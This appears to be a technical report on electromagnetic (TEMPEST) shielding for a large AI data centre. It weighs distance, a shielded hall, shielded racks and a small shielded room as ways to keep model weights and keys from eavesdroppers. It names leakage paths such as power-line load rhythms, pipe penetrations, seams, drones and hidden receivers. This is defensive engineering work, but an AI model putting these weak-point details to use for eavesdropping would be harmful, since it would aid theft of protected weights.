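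Moving the fence out to 400 m would weaken the signal there by only 6 dB, and it would be expensive because the site would grow from 22.5 to 76.5 hectares.

The 46 dB also depends on the eavesdropper staying outside the fence. A drone 50 m above the roof would receive a signal 12 dB stronger than at the fence, and a receiver hidden 10 m from the hall would receive one 26 dB stronger than at the fence. Gabrielson warns that it "is a risk in itself" to assume that nobody can get close enough unobserved.

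The distance rule does not apply to power lines and pipes. If the hall suddenly draws more current, the current in its supply cable rises by the same amount at the fence, so 200 m of distance gives no protection against someone who measures it there.

The 1995 wiring guidance waives power filters above a certain load if the transformer is inside the inspectable space, and this site's load is about 1,000 times that level. But the rule seems to assume that loads mask one another, and GPUs in a training run may not, because they raise and lower their power together.

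DataCenterNews describes NVIDIA's cooling system as a closed loop that carries a mixture of 75% water and 25% propylene glycol from the chips to outdoor dry coolers. If the coolers stand inside the fence, the main cooling pipes never leave the site. The pipes can still carry a signal out of the hall, and if the coolers are 50 m from the fence, distance would weaken it by only 34 dB. The water main, drains and fire main cross the fence, so they need insulating sections.

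### The skin of a shielded hall

The hall's floor, ceiling and walls have a total area of

2 × (100 × 50 + 100 × 10 + 50 × 10) = 13,000 m².

If the builder used steel sheets of 1.2 × 2.4 m, the skin would need about 4,500 sheets and 16 km of seam. Sheets 1.9 mm thick would weigh about 190 tonnes. Seams are the harder part, because a crack 1 cm long would limit the shielding at that point to about 24 dB at 1 GHz, according to the slot formula.

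The attenuation the hall needs depends on how close an eavesdropper can get. For a server emitting at the Class A limit and an eavesdropper at the fence, Kuhn's method gives a requirement of 55 dB. The 100 dB specified by NSA would protect against an eavesdropper standing at the wall.

An Army engineering manual, *Electromagnetic Pulse (EMP) and Tempest Protection for Facilities* (1990), covers both TEMPEST and protection from the radio pulse of a nuclear explosion. Its chapter *EMP and TEMPEST Protection Concepts* associates TEMPEST with 50 dB of shielding from thin steel with clamped joints, and the nuclear pulse with 100 dB from welded steel. Another chapter, *Design and Specification Process*, reports that clamped and bolted structures had not provided more than 50 dB in practice and cost more than welded ones in the long run because of maintenance. A 55 dB requirement would therefore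 suggest welding. If measurements showed the racks emit 20 dB less than the limit, clamped joints might be enough.

Because the hall is so large, its shield needs joints that can move without losing electrical contact. A steel wall 100 m long grows by about 24 mm when it warms by 20 °C. USACE states that its model contract text does not cover these joints, and recommends placing the shield of a large facility at least 1 m inside the outer walls where possible, which would also give testers access to both sides.

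USACE limits each area for the sniffer test to 400 m², so the hall would need at least 33 test areas. If the floor lies on the ground, the team can test it only with the sniffer, because nobody can put an antenna underneath. That leaves 8,000 m² for the attenuation test. At NSA's minimum of one location per 17 m², the team would test about 480 locations and take about 6,200 readings, plus those around doors, pipes and filters.

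### Getting power into the hall

The current in each phase of a three-phase supply is

current = power ÷ (√3 × voltage).

At 480 V, this gives 100,000,000 ÷ (1.732 × 480), or about 120,000 amperes (A) per phase. USACE treats filters above 1,000 A as nonstandard and, for computer loads, advises using filters at half their rating. The largest standard filter could therefore carry 500 A, and the hall would need 241 on each phase. With a filter on every neutral wire as well, the total is 964.

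Connecting all these filters in parallel would be risky. USACE requires parallel filters to share the current to within 5%. *Design and Specification Process* describes how one overheated filter can fail and shift its load onto the others until all are destroyed. The recommended safeguard, which disconnects a failed filter, does not work for filters in parallel. A safer design has 241 separate circuits, each with its own filters. Each circuit would carry 0.42 MW, less than two racks need at full power, so the company would be filtering almost rack by rack even though it had shielded the whole hall.

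A higher voltage reduces the current and the number of filters:

| Supply voltage | Current per phase | Circuits at 500 A | Power lost if one circuit fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 480 V | 120,000 A | 241 | 0.42 MW |
| 13.8 kV | 4,200 A | 9 | 12 MW |
| 34.5 kV | 1,700 A | 4 | 30 MW |

This helps only if a manufacturer can supply the filters. The ratings in USACE's text stop at 480 V, so a filter for 13.8 kV would probably be a special order. *Design and Specification Process* lists insulation breakdown as a typical fault of high-power filters and advises relying on manufacturers who understand high-power effects. The transformers would also have to move inside the shield, and if they lost 1% of the power, they would add 1 MW of heat to the hall. The company should have one full-size filter built and tested before it commits to this design.

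None of these filters would hide the rhythm of a training run. A filter has to pass the mains current, so it also passes changes in load that happen over seconds. Someone measuring the current at the fence might be able to tell when each training step began, even through a filter that attenuates signals by 100 dB from 1 kHz upward.

Energy storage is a better remedy. NVIDIA's current racks contain capacitors that smooth steep swings in load, although NVIDIA presents them as an aid to the power supply, not as a security measure. Hiding a 10 MW swing for 10 seconds would take about 28 kilowatt-hours of storage. That is a small amount of energy, but the equipment would have to deliver and absorb it at 10 MW.

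### Getting water into the hall

Each cubic meter of water absorbs about 42 megajoules when it warms by 10 °C, so removing 100 MW takes 100 ÷ 42, or about 2.4 m³ of water a second. The glycol mixture holds slightly less heat, so it needs about 5% more flow. At 2 m/s, the water needs a total opening area of 1.2 m² going in and the same going out.

The builder could divide the flow among narrow tubes, or keep it in one wide pipe with unbroken metal walls:

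| Way through the shield | Number in each direction | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Pipes 100 mm wide, USACE's limit for 1 GHz | 153 | The cut-off falls to about 200 MHz when they are full of water |
| Tubes 13 mm wide, which have a cut-off of 1.5 GHz when full | About 9,000 | They can clog |
| Tubes 10 mm wide, the limit for 10 GHz in *Design and Specification Process* | About 15,000 | They can clog, and the limit does not allow for water |
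| One unbroken metal pipe, 1.2 m wide, to a heat exchanger | 1 | Every part of the circuit has to be metal |

A metal honeycomb inside one larger pipe can replace the thousands of separate tubes and has the same effect. Strainers could catch debris before it reached the honeycomb.

The last option avoids the opening. The builder welds the pipe to the shield where it enters the hall. Inside, the pipe runs to a heat exchanger, where metal plates separate its water from the water that cools the racks. Radio waves in the hall then cannot reach the water in the outdoor loop, because metal blocks every path. A plastic hose, or a rubber gasket between the plates, could create a gap in the metal. This design is based on how a shield works rather than on the model contracts, so the company would have to test it at full size.

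A company that also wanted protection from a nuclear electromagnetic pulse (EMP) would face conflicting requirements for its pipes. Nonconducting pipe sections are used for TEMPEST, but *EMP and TEMPEST Protection Concepts* advises against them where they increase the threat from the pulse.

### What a shielded hall gains

With a shielded hall, the builder can start before the company has chosen its racks, and the company can later replace them without changing the shield. This is valuable because AI hardware changes much faster than buildings do.

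*Design and Specification Process* calls shielded doors the weakest link and recommends two of them at the main entrance, joined by a steel corridor about 15 m long with no wires in it. According to *EMP and TEMPEST Protection Concepts*, such a corridor can add up to 40 dB of attenuation, and more at low frequencies. A designer should be cautious about relying on this attenuation at high frequencies, because a corridor 2.1 m high has a cut-off frequency of only about 70 MHz.

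The shield does not protect against a receiver inside the hall. A technician could leave one a meter from a rack, as close as the antenna in the *Kraken* experiment. Thiergart and colleagues propose requiring two authorized people to be present whenever anyone is in the protected area, which would reduce this risk.

Little public evidence is available from shielded data centers. The manufacturer Holland Shielding states that it has worked with several universities to develop, test and install a shielded cage for data centers, but does not name a site. This suggests such cages exist, but not that anyone has built one for 100 MW. The faults listed in *Design and Specification Process* are more useful. They include overheating, insulation breakdown, filters that installers connected backwards and filters that leaked oil. An inspector would have to check each of the hundreds of filters in one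 hall.

### Shielded racks

Cooling a shielded rack with air alone would be impractical. Removing 227 kW with a 10 °C rise takes about 19 m³ of air per second. At 3 m/s, that requires vents with an area of about 6 m² on each side, but the front of the enclosure is only 1.9 m².

Liquid cooling makes shielded racks possible. NVIDIA describes the current rack as fanless and fully liquid-cooled, with water entering at 45 °C. At full power, the rack would need 5.4 liters of water a second, which could enter through 21 tubes, each 13 mm wide, and leave through another 21. If 1% of the heat still escaped into the air inside the enclosure, a fan and a pair of honeycomb vents 300 mm square could remove it.

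Fiber is easier still. NVIDIA gives the rack's network capacity as 32.4 terabytes a second, counting both directions, which equals 162 links of 800 gigabits a second. If each link has its own metal tube 5 mm wide, and the tubes' centers are 10 mm apart, they fit in a plate about 13 cm square. The management cables have to be fiber too.

Filtering the power takes more space. Each rack draws up to 273 A per phase, so it needs filters rated for about 550 A. At four per rack, the site would need 2,224 filters. GIGABYTE's *AI DLC POD NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* lists four power shelves of 110 kW in each rack. If each shelf had its own supply cable, the site would need four times as many filters, though each could be smaller.

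Ready-made enclosures may not fit. ETS-Lindgren sells one for racks of 42 units (each unit is 44 mm high) and also offers custom sizes. GIGABYTE's rack has 48 units, so it is about 27 cm taller. The buyer would need a custom enclosure and a heat rating for the complete rack with its doors closed.

Maintenance is the strongest objection to shielding individual pieces of equipment. *EMP and TEMPEST Protection Concepts* calls this approach inflexible, very expensive and very difficult to maintain, and points out that the equipment is vulnerable while its panels are open. It recommends the approach mainly where the equipment is spread over a large area or makes up a small part of a building. Neither condition applies to this design, which has 556 racks in one hall.

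Suppose technicians open each rack for an hour once a month, which would be about 6,700 openings a year. If they happened at random times, at least one rack would be open about half the time. An eavesdropper could wait for an opening but would receive signals only from the open rack.

Technicians could shut a rack down before opening it, but NVIDIA designed the rack so that they can replace a network switch tray while the rest of it keeps running. The company would have to either give up that advantage or run the rack with its shielding open during the replacement.

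The enclosures' door seals also need maintenance. The 556 racks have two doors each, with about 7 km of door edge in total that must make good contact. Wear should not be a problem at one opening a month, but dirt and corrosion could be.

Shielding only the compute racks might not be enough, because some of the management racks might also handle unencrypted weights. GIGABYTE lists 12 management racks for every 8 compute racks, a ratio that would add 834 racks to the hall. Shielding them too would increase the total area of the enclosures from 7,100 m² to about 17,800 m², more than the surface area of the whole hall. The company could avoid shielding the extra racks by encrypting data before it leaves each compute rack, which would make the network between the racks BLACK.

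### A small shielded room

The fourth design protects only the equipment with the smallest and most valuable secrets. In Guo and Tomlinson's terms, this would include parts of the management zone, where administrators configure the system, and of the access zone, which checks who may use it. The room would hold the master keys, the administrators' screens and the encryptors for links that leave the site.

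An 8 × 6 × 3 m room needs 180 m² of shielding, about 1.4% as much as the hall. Its floor area is 48 m², just within the 50 m² limit of NAVFAC's model contract for shielded rooms, so the company could start from an existing specification. The 20 kW of equipment draws 24 A per phase at 480 V and needs only one set of ordinary filters. Two honeycomb vents about 75 cm square could supply the cooling air. NSA's minimum works out to 11 test locations and 143 readings, which should take much less time than the thousands needed for the hall.

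The main weakness is that keys must also be used outside the shielded room. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues calls for weights to remain encrypted until they reach the GPU or other AI chip that uses them. Each chip therefore needs a key, and an eavesdropper near the chip might recover it. The company can limit the damage by giving every chip a different key and changing the keys often. Someone who recovered one key could then read only the data sent to that chip while the key was in use. The master keys would stay in the shielded room.

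If the researchers' screens were in a city office, they would need a second small room there, and that room could be a better use of money than more shielding in the hall.

### Comparing the designs

| Design | What it protects | What it leaves exposed | What to settle before construction | How to accept it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance alone | Equipment with weak emissions, against an eavesdropper at the fence | Power lines and pipes; anything within reach of a drone or someone inside the fence | The fence line and the positions of transformers and coolers | Measure attenuation from the hall to the fence, and look for known activity in the supply current |
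| Shielded hall | All equipment in the hall, against anyone outside it | Equipment near a receiver inside the hall; slow changes in power use | The floor, expansion joints, supply voltage, filters, pipe entries and doors | Check every seam with a sniffer and take about 6,200 attenuation readings |
| Shielded racks | Each closed rack, even against someone in the hall | Open racks, unshielded switches and storage; slow changes in power use | Floor space and strength, filter positions and pipe connections | Fully test one loaded rack, then give every rack a short test |
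| Small shielded room | Master keys, consoles and encryptors | GPUs and the keys they are using; slow changes in power use | The room's position, its door and its fiber routes | Take at least 143 readings, and also test the door, joints and filters |

On these assumptions, the company should probably combine distance with the small shielded room. The room is cheap compared with the other shields, and it protects the master keys and consoles. No published experiment comes close to recovering weights from a GPU 200 m away. The company should also smooth its power use, because none of the four designs hides slow changes in load.

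This choice provides less shielding than the SL5 draft requires. To be able to meet the draft later, a company could leave space around the racks, make the floor strong enough for the enclosures and route the power so that each rack could have its own filters. Shielding the hall later would be much harder, because the floor shield has to go under everything else.

Different assumptions could lead to a different choice:

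| Changed assumption | Effect | Likely choice |
|---|---|---|
| Another company rents part of the hall | An eavesdropper could be 5 m away, where the signal is 32 dB stronger than at the fence | Shielded racks |
| The fence is 50 m away | The signal at the fence is 12 dB stronger | Distance and the small room, if measured emissions are at least 12 dB lower |
| Tests detect data from most racks at the fence | Distance is not enough | Shielded hall |
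| Tests detect data from only a few racks | Most racks need no shield | Shields for those racks |
| Data leave the compute racks unencrypted, and the racks need shielding | Up to 1,390 racks need enclosures | Shielded hall |
| The company cannot control which software runs on the GPUs | A malicious program could transmit on purpose | Shielded hall or racks |
| The site has 320 compute racks instead of 556 | The rack enclosures need 4,100 m² of metal instead of 7,100 m² | No change |

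The supply voltage and the temperature rise of the water affect the cost of a shielded hall but do not change the choice. The most important unknown is how strongly a current AI rack emits signals that depend on its data. The company could measure one rack in a shielded test chamber before finishing the design of the building. The test should include the rack's power cables, because a rack with weak radio emissions could still send a strong signal down the supply line.
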